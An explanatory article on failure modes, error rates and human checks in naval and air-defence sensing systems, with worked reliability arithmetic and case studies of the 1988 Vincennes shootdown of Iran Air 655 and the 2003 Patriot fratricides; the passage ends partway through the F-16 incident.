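# Failure modes and error rates in automated military sensing systems

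## Failure modes, error rates and human checks in a warship's combat system

A warship's combat system is the set of sensors, computers and weapons that the crew uses to find and identify objects around the ship and, if necessary, shoot at them. A naval radar picks up far more echoes from aircraft, boats, birds, rain and coastline than people could plot by hand, so software sorts the echoes, follows each object and proposes an identity for it. Crew members on watch in the combat information center read the sensor displays and direct the weapons. They have to decide how much to check before anyone acts on what the displays show.

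That decision depends on the equipment's failure modes and error rates. A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, such as showing an old position as current. An error rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by a stated number of opportunities for error, under stated conditions. A watchstander who knows both knows which errors to look for and how often to expect them. Both ideas apply equally to sensing systems on land and in the air.

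### A radar contact on its way through the ship

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) sorts the parts of a combat system into three groups. Detect components find and track targets, control components identify them and decide whether to engage, and engage components schedule and carry out the shooting. Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can complete the whole sequence in seconds, according to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), a Navy article. Suppose an Aegis destroyer's radar beam hits a distant aircraft.

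The radar's processor reports an echo only when the signal stands far enough above the background. The typical failure at this step is a miss, in which the system fails to report a real target. Weather can cause a miss. In a chart of 20 Navy live-fire exercises published by CIMSEC, a naval affairs forum, the environment changed the range at which the SPY-1, the long-serving Aegis radar, began tracking a target by as much as a factor of three to four. Aegis crews can also filter out slow-flying seabirds so that they do not swamp the computer, according to Defense Media Network. A filter that removes small, slow objects may also remove a drone. An Army report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* records a miss on land. On 1 March 2026, combined forces intercepted most of an Iranian attack, but one drone went undetected before it hit Port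 Shuaiba, Kuwait, and killed six US soldiers.

If the radar does report the aircraft, software opens a track, which is a running record of one object's position, motion and identity. The software must then assign each new measurement to the right track. This is easy with one aircraft in an empty sky, but when several fly close together, a measurement of one may be added to another's track, and the two tracks can swap aircraft, so that what the crew has learned about one is attached to the other. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a fiscal year 2009 report from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, lists this fault in tests of new IFF equipment, which sends a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Testers saw false targets and targets that swapped track identities.

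A track can also belong to the right object and still be wrong about where it is. Radar measurements are noisy, so the software blends each one with a prediction from the track's past. In its simplest form the rule is:

new position = predicted position + g × (measured position − predicted position)

Here g, the gain, is a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction puts the aircraft 50 miles away and the radar measures 48, a gain of 0.2 gives an estimate of 49.6 miles and a gain of 0.8 gives 48.4. The low gain gives the better estimate if the two-mile difference was noise. But if the pilot has just turned towards the ship, the low gain makes the track lag behind the aircraft. Bath notes that most combat systems use different gains for different jobs, with low gains for predicting an intercept point well ahead and high gains for matching the next measurement to a track.

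The next step is identification. The shipboard IFF set sends a query and matches any reply to a radar track, using timing and bearing signals from the radar, according to the Federation of American Scientists' description of the Navy's AN/UPX-29. The combat system then applies what the Navy calls doctrine, a set of predetermined rules for which combinations of evidence are enough to classify an object as friendly or hostile. IFF can confirm a friend, but a missing reply proves little, because an enemy, a neutral aircraft and a friend with a dead transponder may all fail to answer the military code. A rule that counts a missing reply heavily against an aircraft will classify a friend with a dead transponder as a threat.

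The result then appears on a display and is sent by data link to displays aboard other ships. Links deliver data late or lose some of it, so a symbol may mark where an aircraft was some time ago. They can also lose the aircraft's identity. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2014, *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, describes a large exercise in June 2013 in which some units could not pass identifications from the new IFF equipment directly over Link 16, the main tactical data link, because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. When this happens, one crew knows that an aircraft is friendly, but another may see it on screen without that label.

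At this step, a person decides. Watermolen reports that the Navy tells crews about defects its engineers have found but not yet fixed, so that operators can work around them. This is sensible, but it makes the system's safety depend partly on what a watchstander can remember with perhaps less than a minute to decide. The failure mode here is accepting a wrong label. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for it, makes that more likely.

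In the last stage, the ship fires at the target's predicted position because the missile takes time to arrive, and any error in the track grows with the length of the prediction. If the error grows too large, the missile's own seeker may not find the target. The newer IFF equipment offers one more check just before weapon release, a "lethal interrogation" that triggers a reply even from a transponder on standby. DOT&E found that neither Aegis nor the Army's Patriot missile system could make full use of it in the 2013 exercise.

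Bath lists the measures that the US services share for assessing the resulting air picture, and they correspond fairly closely to these failures. A picture is complete when every object has a track, so each miss lowers completeness. It is clear when it holds no spurious or ambiguous tracks, and continuous when tracks are long-lived and stable. Separate measures cover whether each track has an identity label and whether that label is correct. The distinction matters in practice because a crew under pressure to clear unknowns off its screen can label every track and so make the picture less accurate.

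### Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis

Engineers try to find failure modes by analysis before they occur at sea. Their standard method is failure modes, effects and criticality analysis. Its classic text is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), usually called MIL-STD-1629A. The department cancelled the standard in 1998 without replacing it, but engineers still use it widely.

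The analyst draws the system as blocks and considers how each block's output could fail. A block might start too early, fail to start, work intermittently, fail to stop, fail during use or deliver degraded output. For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect on the block, the next larger assembly and the whole system, how an operator would notice the failure, and what could compensate for it. The analyst also assigns each mode a severity category based on its worst potential consequence, from Category I, which may cause death or the loss of a weapon system, to Category IV, which requires only an unscheduled repair. If an operator would have no way of noticing a failure, the analyst must also consider the effect of a second failure occurring in addition to the first.

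The criticality part puts a number on each mode:

C_m = β × α × λ_p × t

- C_m is the criticality number of the failure mode, the expected number of losses of a given severity that this mode causes during the period.
- λ_p (lambda) is the failure rate of the part, usually in failures per million hours.
- α (alpha) is the share of the part's failures that take this form. Over all modes of one part the shares add up to 1.
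- β (beta) is the probability that the loss in question follows, given that the mode has occurred.
- t is the duration of the mission phase, in hours or operating cycles.

Values for α come from counts of past failures where such counts exist. For a common type of transistor, the Reliability Analysis Center's handbook *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) lists 57% of failures as excessive leakage current, 34% as low breakdown voltage and 9% as an open circuit. Values for β usually come from the analyst's judgement. The standard gives only bands: 1 for a certain loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable one, up to 0.1 for a possible one and 0 for no effect.

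One example is a shipboard IFF interrogator, the unit that transmits the identification query. BAE Systems' *Digital interrogator product family* (2025), the maker's data sheet for the US Navy's standard models, gives a mean time between failures of more than 4,000 hours for most of them. If failures come at a constant rate, that is at most 250 per million hours. Over a 24-hour day, λ_p × t is then at most 0.006, or six failures in a thousand days. The sheet also gives a built-in test detection rate of 98% of faults. In the table, the remaining 2% are all assumed to take the most awkward form, a reply reported on the wrong bearing. The other shares and all the β values are invented for illustration, and the loss is Category I, for instance a missile fired at a friendly aircraft.

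| Failure mode of the interrogator | What the watchstander sees | α | β | C_m per million days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no questions | A fault warning, and no friendly replies from anyone | 0.70 | 0.01 | 42 |
| Hears only strong replies | A fault warning, and distant friends without replies | 0.28 | 0.02 | 34 |
| Reports replies on the wrong bearing | Normal operation, with some replies attached to the wrong tracks | 0.02 | 0.50 | 60 |

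The wrong-bearing fault is the rarest mode but ranks as the most critical, because nothing warns the crew. Adding the criticality numbers of the three modes gives the whole unit's number for this severity, about 136 per million days. The ranking depends on the analyst's judgement. If a second analyst sets β for the wrong-bearing fault at 0.25 instead of 0.50, the fault drops from first place to last. The Department of Defense's guidance in the standard limits criticality numbers to indicating relative priorities, because they rest on subjective judgements.

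### Wrong answers from equipment that works

MIL-STD-1629A states in its opening section that it does not apply to software. The reason is that λ_p, the part failure rate, describes parts that wear, crack or overheat. Across many copies of a part, these failures come at a fairly steady rate per hour, which engineers can count. Software does not wear out, but a rule that misjudges a certain combination of speed, height and IFF reply will do so every time that combination occurs. The number of errors therefore depends on what flies past the ship and hardly at all on the hours of operation. A spare unit does not help, because a second copy of the program gives the same wrong answer. The built-in test does not report the error either, because it was made to find other kinds of fault.

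A combat system can have problems that would not appear in a table of broken parts. DOT&E's fiscal year 2012 report, *Mark XIIA IFF*, records no hardware or software failures in the Navy's late 2011 tests of its new IFF equipment, and the individual components met their requirements. But it also records problems integrating the equipment with Aegis that "could cause incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences". In the 2013 exercise, DOT&E found that Aegis at first could not come online because the manual gave the wrong start-up procedure for the interrogator.

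The method can partly cover such cases. The Reliability Analysis Center describes a functional version, which starts from what each block is supposed to do instead of from its hardware. An analyst could enter "labels a friendly aircraft as hostile" as a failure mode, trace its effects and ask how a watchstander would notice. This is worth doing for any identification software, but it only identifies possible errors, and tests are needed to measure how often they occur.

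Learned classifiers make this harder. Developers build one by fitting a model with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers to a large set of labelled examples, whereas Aegis doctrine consists of rules that people wrote and can read. Ordinary testing methods suffice for rule-based software, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers are less able to generalise from particular tests of a learned model, according to the guidebook, because its outputs can change with small changes in the input and depend in complicated ways on the training data, and the numbers inside it generally have no plain meaning that an engineer could inspect.

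### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Any system that sorts objects into threats and non-threats can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm, either by reporting a target where there is none or by classifying a harmless object as a threat. Most such systems compute a score for each object, such as the strength of its echo or how closely it resembles a known missile, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better sensor or additional information.

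How often an alarm is right depends on something else as well, the base rate, which is the share of all observed objects that really are targets. Imagine a ship that holds 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile. The system detects 95% of hostile objects and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. It will then flag, on average, 4.75 of the 5 hostile tracks and 19.9 of the 995 harmless ones. Of about 25 alarms, fewer than 5 are real. The predictive value, which is the probability that an object the system calls a target is one, comes to 4.75 ÷ 24.65, or about 19%. In general:

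predictive value = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the share of real targets that the system detects, f the share of harmless objects on which it raises an alarm, and b the base rate. The same equipment in a battle where half of the 1,000 tracks are hostile would have a predictive value of about 98%. A crew that learned to trust its alarms in exercises full of simulated attackers would therefore trust them far too much on a quiet patrol beside a civil air route.

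A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hostile tracks. Suppose it cuts the false alarm rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 80%. Two alarms in three are now real, but the system misses one hostile track in five, up from one in twenty. Which setting is better depends on how the harm from a missile that gets through compares with the harm from shooting down an airliner, and that comparison can't be derived from the radar's properties.

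The example also shows why an error rate means little without its denominator. The system makes about 20 mistakes across all 1,000 tracks, so a manufacturer could describe it as 98% accurate. A device that never raised an alarm would score 99.5%, because its only mistakes would be the 5 real targets it missed. Evaluators therefore need to calculate two separate rates, misses as a share of real targets and false alarms as a share of harmless objects.

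### What a test can prove

Tests supply these rates, and the number of trials limits what they can establish. Suppose a system gives a wrong output with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, a tester needs enough trials that a system with an error rate of 1% would get through all of them less than 5% of the time:

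0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without an error, a figure that Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* calculates for factory inspection. A hundred error-free trials are not enough, because a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would produce them about 37% of the time. If one error occurs, 473 trials are needed. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 error-free trials.

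Navies rarely get such numbers from live tests. Twenty trials without an error, the same number as the exercises in the radar chart, would show only that the error rate is below about 14%. Bad weather and flaws in how the Navy ran its 2011 IFF test left DOT&E with too little data to fully assess how the equipment would perform in realistic operations. The Navy still approved full production in July 2012, based on the component results. Simulation can supply many more trials, but their results also depend on the simulator's assumptions about targets and weather.

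Even a large test measures reliability only under the conditions it covers. ASTM (2021), a standards body, accordingly defines reliability as the probability that a product will work for a given time "under specified conditions". The calculation behind the 299 trials assumes that they are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in service. If every trial took place in calm weather against single aircraft, the result does not show how the system would perform in a storm or against a formation.

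For this reason the US military separates developmental tests, which check whether a design meets its technical specification, from operational tests, in which ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions. Operational tests often uncover problems that the more structured developmental tests could not, because users handle equipment in ways its designers did not foresee, as DOT&E has observed of Army equipment.

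With a learned classifier, the conditions of training matter as much as those of testing. Training fits the model to its examples and does not constrain how it handles an object unlike any of them. The model will normally still produce a label, sometimes with a high score. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023), written for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It gives the example of a mislabelled object that then informs a targeting decision. A measured error rate no longer applies when that happens. It also stops applying, at least in part, when developers retrain the model or change the software around it, because the tests measured a different system. After the 2011 trial, the IFF program office issued new software to fix the faults, so DOT&E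 asked for further testing.

### Approval, veto and audit

Neither analysis nor testing removes all errors, so a person checks the automated output before anyone acts on it. This is called human verification. How much protection it gives depends on when in the sequence the person checks, and three arrangements are common.

The most demanding human check requires a person to approve each output before the system acts. If the person is busy or unsure, the system waits. In the example above, the watchstander would have about 25 alarms to judge, about 20 of them false. Suppose the watchstander rejects 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly rejects 5% of the real ones. About 4.5 real alarms and 2 false ones remain, and the predictive value rises from 19% to 69%. However, the check takes time, and the watchstander dismisses one in twenty of the real threats that the system detected.

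That gain assumes that the person's errors are independent of the machine's. Bath makes the same assumption in a formula for layered missile defence. If each layer destroys a given attacker with probability P and the layers fail independently, N layers destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − P)^N. Bath adds that layers with different technologies are more likely to fail independently. Likewise, an independent check uses information other than what produced the output under review, such as a radio call to the aircraft or a camera image. A watchstander who rereads the track's label and speed from the same display adds little, because whatever misled the software also affects what the display shows.

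In a second arrangement, the system acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. This suits attacks that come too fast for a person to approve each response, and it can work well if the veto window is long enough for a real check. But a watchstander who is looking at another screen, or who has three alarms to judge in ten seconds, lets the action go ahead without having decided anything. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, accounts for such differences by basing the required testing partly on how much control the software has.

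Under the remaining arrangement, a person audits samples, usually after the fact. This cannot stop any particular error, so it is better suited to outputs that others can still correct, such as labels in an image archive, than to weapons. An audit does provide an error rate from real service, which no test beforehand can give. The arithmetic of the 299 trials applies here too, so an audit can easily overlook rare misses. In the example, about 975 tracks raise no alarm, and on average 0.25 of them are hostile. An auditor who examined 299 such tracks at random would find a missed attacker only about 7% of the time.

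Approval and veto are even less effective against misses when the person sees only the alarms, as is usual. If the system never forms a track for an object, the crew has nothing to approve, veto or sample, and can find the object only with another sensor or a lookout.

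## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct radar data, wrong identification

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had tracked the aircraft correctly throughout its seven minutes in the air and recorded a steady climb.

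Most of the evidence comes from the official inquiry for US Central Command, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), which compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes recorded the radar tracks and the buttons that most console operators pressed, but analysts could not recover what the captain and the officers beside him had selected on their own displays. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added written comments.

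The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, having opened fire four minutes before the airliner took off. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military aircraft, and commanders had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another US warship, USS Stark, by mistake.

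### Seven minutes

The table follows Fogarty's timeline. Times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Minute | What Aegis recorded | What happened in the combat information center |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy". Several people believe they hear a report of fighters taking off. |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The track number changes from 4474 to 4131. |
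| 06:49 | About 40 miles | The ship radios its first warning. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14. One of the ship's two guns jams. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | Vincennes tells the task force commander that it will engage an F-14 at 20 miles. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner. |
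| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain, William Rogers, holds fire. |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Late in this minute, reports of falling altitude start to reach Rogers. |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles leave about 17 seconds later and hit at 06:54:43, at 13,500 feet. |

### A reply from another aircraft

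Any aircraft can answer an IFF query in Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit, and Aegis recorded no other reply for its track. But the identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, which intelligence had linked with Iranian F-14s, on a separate indicator.

Fogarty traces the error to the way this indicator filtered replies. It showed those from inside a "range gate", a window the operator positioned by hand. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the display followed the airliner towards the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield. That morning, a layer of air above the sea was carrying radio signals well beyond their usual range. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the query, and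 the supervisor would have mistaken its reply for the airliner's.

Nobody ever identified the parked aircraft, so this remains an inference, though it fits the gate setting and the weather. The tactical information coordinator, who helped maintain the air picture, queried the airliner again after the F-14 report and got only a Mode III reply. The reply was correct, but it didn't rule out a fighter, because a fighter can leave its military transponder off. Iranian F-4s that threatened US ships in April 1988 had sent no IFF replies all day.

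Crowe did not consider the F-14 misidentification critical. He argued that without it the track would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. That is probably right, but then the problem lies in the rule that produced the first label. Under task force guidance, crews were to label all tracks from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so an airliner from Bandar Abbas was presumed hostile until there was evidence otherwise. The radar could not provide that evidence because its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crist promised to have the guidance corrected.

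### One aircraft, two track numbers

Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The computers on Vincennes matched the two tracks to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474.

Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester assigned track number 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. Anyone on Vincennes who entered the old number would have seen the strike aircraft's course, speed and height. One operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when the strike aircraft was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots.

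Fogarty concludes that no mix-up of tracks occurred, because track number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. This rules out a computer error, but a person could still have used an old number. Two watchstanders later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, much closer to the strike aircraft's speed than to the 380 knots Aegis recorded. But they also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which fits neither aircraft at that time. The reused number may have added to the confusion, but it does not explain the supposed descent, because 4474 had left the system before reports of falling altitude began to reach Rogers.

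### A climb reported as a descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. According to Crist, the reported rate of descent was 1,000 feet per mile.

Correct altitude figures were available throughout the ship. The radio operators warning the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. Within seconds of Rogers turning the firing key, the combat system sent other ships an altitude of 12,500 feet. The air-warfare officer sat beside Rogers, directly in front of a readout, but did not check it before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the officer testified.

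Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or may have swapped the two figures when reading the display. Ranges of 11, 10 and then 9 miles, heard as thousands of feet, would suggest that the aircraft was losing exactly 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. This doesn't prove that the coordinator swapped the figures, but a swap would account for the reported rate of descent.

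Three other watchstanders supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached their conclusion independently. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they did not. If four people each misread a display one time in ten, all four will be wrong together once in 10,000 times when their errors are independent, but one time in ten when three of them are repeating what the first said over a shared voice circuit.

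Some of the memories probably date from after the missiles hit. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft passed through that height only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have decided the outcome, given how little time was left.

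### Checks that failed to clear the airliner

The identification supervisor looked for a matching flight in the airline schedule as soon as the track appeared. Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 06:20 GMT but took off 27 minutes late. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that the combat information center was dark and that a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai confused the lookup. A more basic weakness was that a timetable can confirm a flight that leaves on time, but the lack of a matching entry is weak evidence of what an aircraft in the air is.

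The ship's crew also took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. Vincennes sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to the civil frequency, because the climb away from an airport is busy and the flight crew had to talk to two control centres. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, so Fogarty recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's IFF code, which its pilot would recognise.

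The pilot was talking to air traffic control throughout the flight and made a routine position report at about 06:54. Listening to that conversation would have provided an independent check, but US ships carried too few civil-band radios to monitor the distress frequency and talk to controllers at the same time. On the frigate Sides, two crew members judged the aircraft to be a regular airliner, and the captain decided that it was no threat, partly because of its path and the absence of any fighter radar signal. Sides was not in the aircraft's path, which made it easier to stay calm. Fogarty's timeline does not record Sides passing either judgement to Vincennes.

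### The gunboat battle

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible air threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. When the forward gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from the consoles and the lights in the large displays flickered. Too many people were using the main internal voice circuit, and its quality became so poor that the crew had to switch between two channels.

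Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer from the air-defence console to the seat beside him, and had also made that officer responsible for radio reports to the task force commander. A less experienced officer took over the console. According to the tapes, this officer pressed "engage" several times without first selecting a weapon, and a missile operator asked more than 20 times for permission to switch on a guidance radar before the request went through. Crist concluded that the arrangement had removed a second check on what the console operators were reporting, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

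### "It functioned as designed"

Fogarty judged Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that "it functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The crew's error was the reverse of automation bias, because they trusted each other over the system's correct data.

The opposing view is that a display that is easy to misread is itself a failure mode, even if every figure on it is correct. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time. The small readout at each console showed the current altitude next to the range, but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so a watchstander had to compare it with the previous figure from memory. The IFF indicator let its range gate drift away from the selected aircraft, so it could attach another aircraft's reply to the selected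 track. A functional failure analysis would treat this as serious because the operator gets no warning of it.

Crowe replied that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracks, and that people still had to make that judgement. This is a fair description of the specification, but it doesn't address whether the equipment gave people what they needed to judge. Crowe evidently had doubts himself, because after visiting an Aegis mock-up he recommended more work on the display design so that a captain could pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between screens.

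The recommended changes closely match the errors. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, to find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track, and to investigate the failing voice circuit. Crowe suggested an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also wanted crews to practise with target drones flying airliner routes and sending airliner codes. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the displays would change and Aegis operators would undergo psychological testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

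Still, the crew could have avoided the error with the display they had. The radio operators read the altitude correctly from the same system, and the air-warfare officer needed only to look down to see it. A better screen would have made the mistake easier to notice, but a crew relying on spoken reports could still have missed it.

The case also shows why a sensor's error rate is not the same as the error rate of the identifications people make from it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 aircraft leave a shared airfield. Ten are fighters that always answer with a military code, and for 5% of the 90 airliners, a badly placed gate picks up a reply from a parked fighter. The operator will report 10 real fighters and, on average, 4.5 false ones, so only 69% of the fighter reports will be right even though the equipment decoded every reply correctly. Nobody measured the real rate at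 which operators attached replies to the wrong aircraft, and a test of the receiver alone could not have revealed it.

Recent experience may also have led crews to underestimate how common airliners were. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times, but only 2 of those challenges were to airliners, while 125 were to Iranian military aircraft. Oman's control centre handled at least 1,775 airline flights in the week ending 13 July. The two counts cover different areas and dates, but they suggest that airliners were common and that crews rarely had reason to challenge them.

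### Scenario fulfilment

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of a situation unconsciously distort new information to fit it. On this account, the coordinator was sure the aircraft was an attacking F-14 and so perceived a descent that the display did not show.

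The direction of the errors supports this. People remembered the aircraft as lower, faster and more clearly military than it was, and some thought it had veered towards a US ship. Random misreadings would have made it look harmless about as often as threatening. The air-warfare officer also admitted the intelligence warnings and the earlier F-14 flights had influenced the assessment.

The timing fits this explanation less well, because the altitudes reaching Rogers stayed correct for more than three minutes after the F-14 report spread through the ship at 06:50. If conviction alone had distorted what people saw, the errors should have begun earlier, although stress was also rising as the aircraft approached. The first error doesn't need a psychological explanation, because the Mode II reply was probably a real signal from another aircraft. Confusion between range and altitude could account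 for much of the reported descent, and expectation would then explain why nobody questioned it.

Some of the crew's actions also do not fit scenario fulfilment. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers also let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing, against the air-warfare officer's advice, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and were explaining a single event whose outcome they already knew. Scenario fulfilment plausibly explains why the false reports went unchecked, but the record cannot show that it caused those reports.

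The errors persisted after the engagement. Vincennes' report afterwards described an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour). Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry contradicted all three of his claims.

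### TADMUS

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects the crews of highly automated warships, and Crist proposed building overload and stress into battle simulations. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers developed training in which teams practised sharing information and correcting each other's errors under pressure. They also built a prototype display that plotted each contact's altitude against its range over time, showing a climb or descent as a line. Another part of the screen listed the evidence for and against treating the contact as a threat.

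The researchers tested the display with experienced officers in simulated air-defence scenarios. Officers using it picked out more critical contacts early and needed fewer exchanges to clarify what was happening. These results support the criticism of the 1988 displays, but they come from a simulator and do not show how often a crew at sea would mistake an airliner for a fighter.

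## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. Between those two losses, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The Patriot software labelled friendly aircraft as missiles and the crews believed it, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from their combat system.

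Patriot is a land-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers watch the displays. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

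Patriot's job in Iraq was to defend against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through every step, so crews used automatic mode against them. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

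### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired an interceptor, which hit the aircraft at about 17,900 feet and killed both men aboard.

The fullest official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq much more closely.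 That would have reduced false alarms, at some risk of missing a weapon Iraq was not known to have.

An IFF reply would have prevented the classification. The battery queried the aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, and got no reply. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. However, the inquiry found no firm evidence that the IFF transponder responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning.

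The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, the aircraft would not have transmitted a Mode 1 reply either.

The crew therefore saw the symbol of an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, with no friendly reply. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link to the battalion and could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, but the inquiry's figure is probably better because the investigators had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

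The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited. The inquiry thought the software would have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

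### The F-16

On 24 March, an F-16 pilot flying about 30 miles south of Najaf found that a ground radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged a Patriot battery's radar but hurt nobody, a Central Command spokesman told Fox News. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site.

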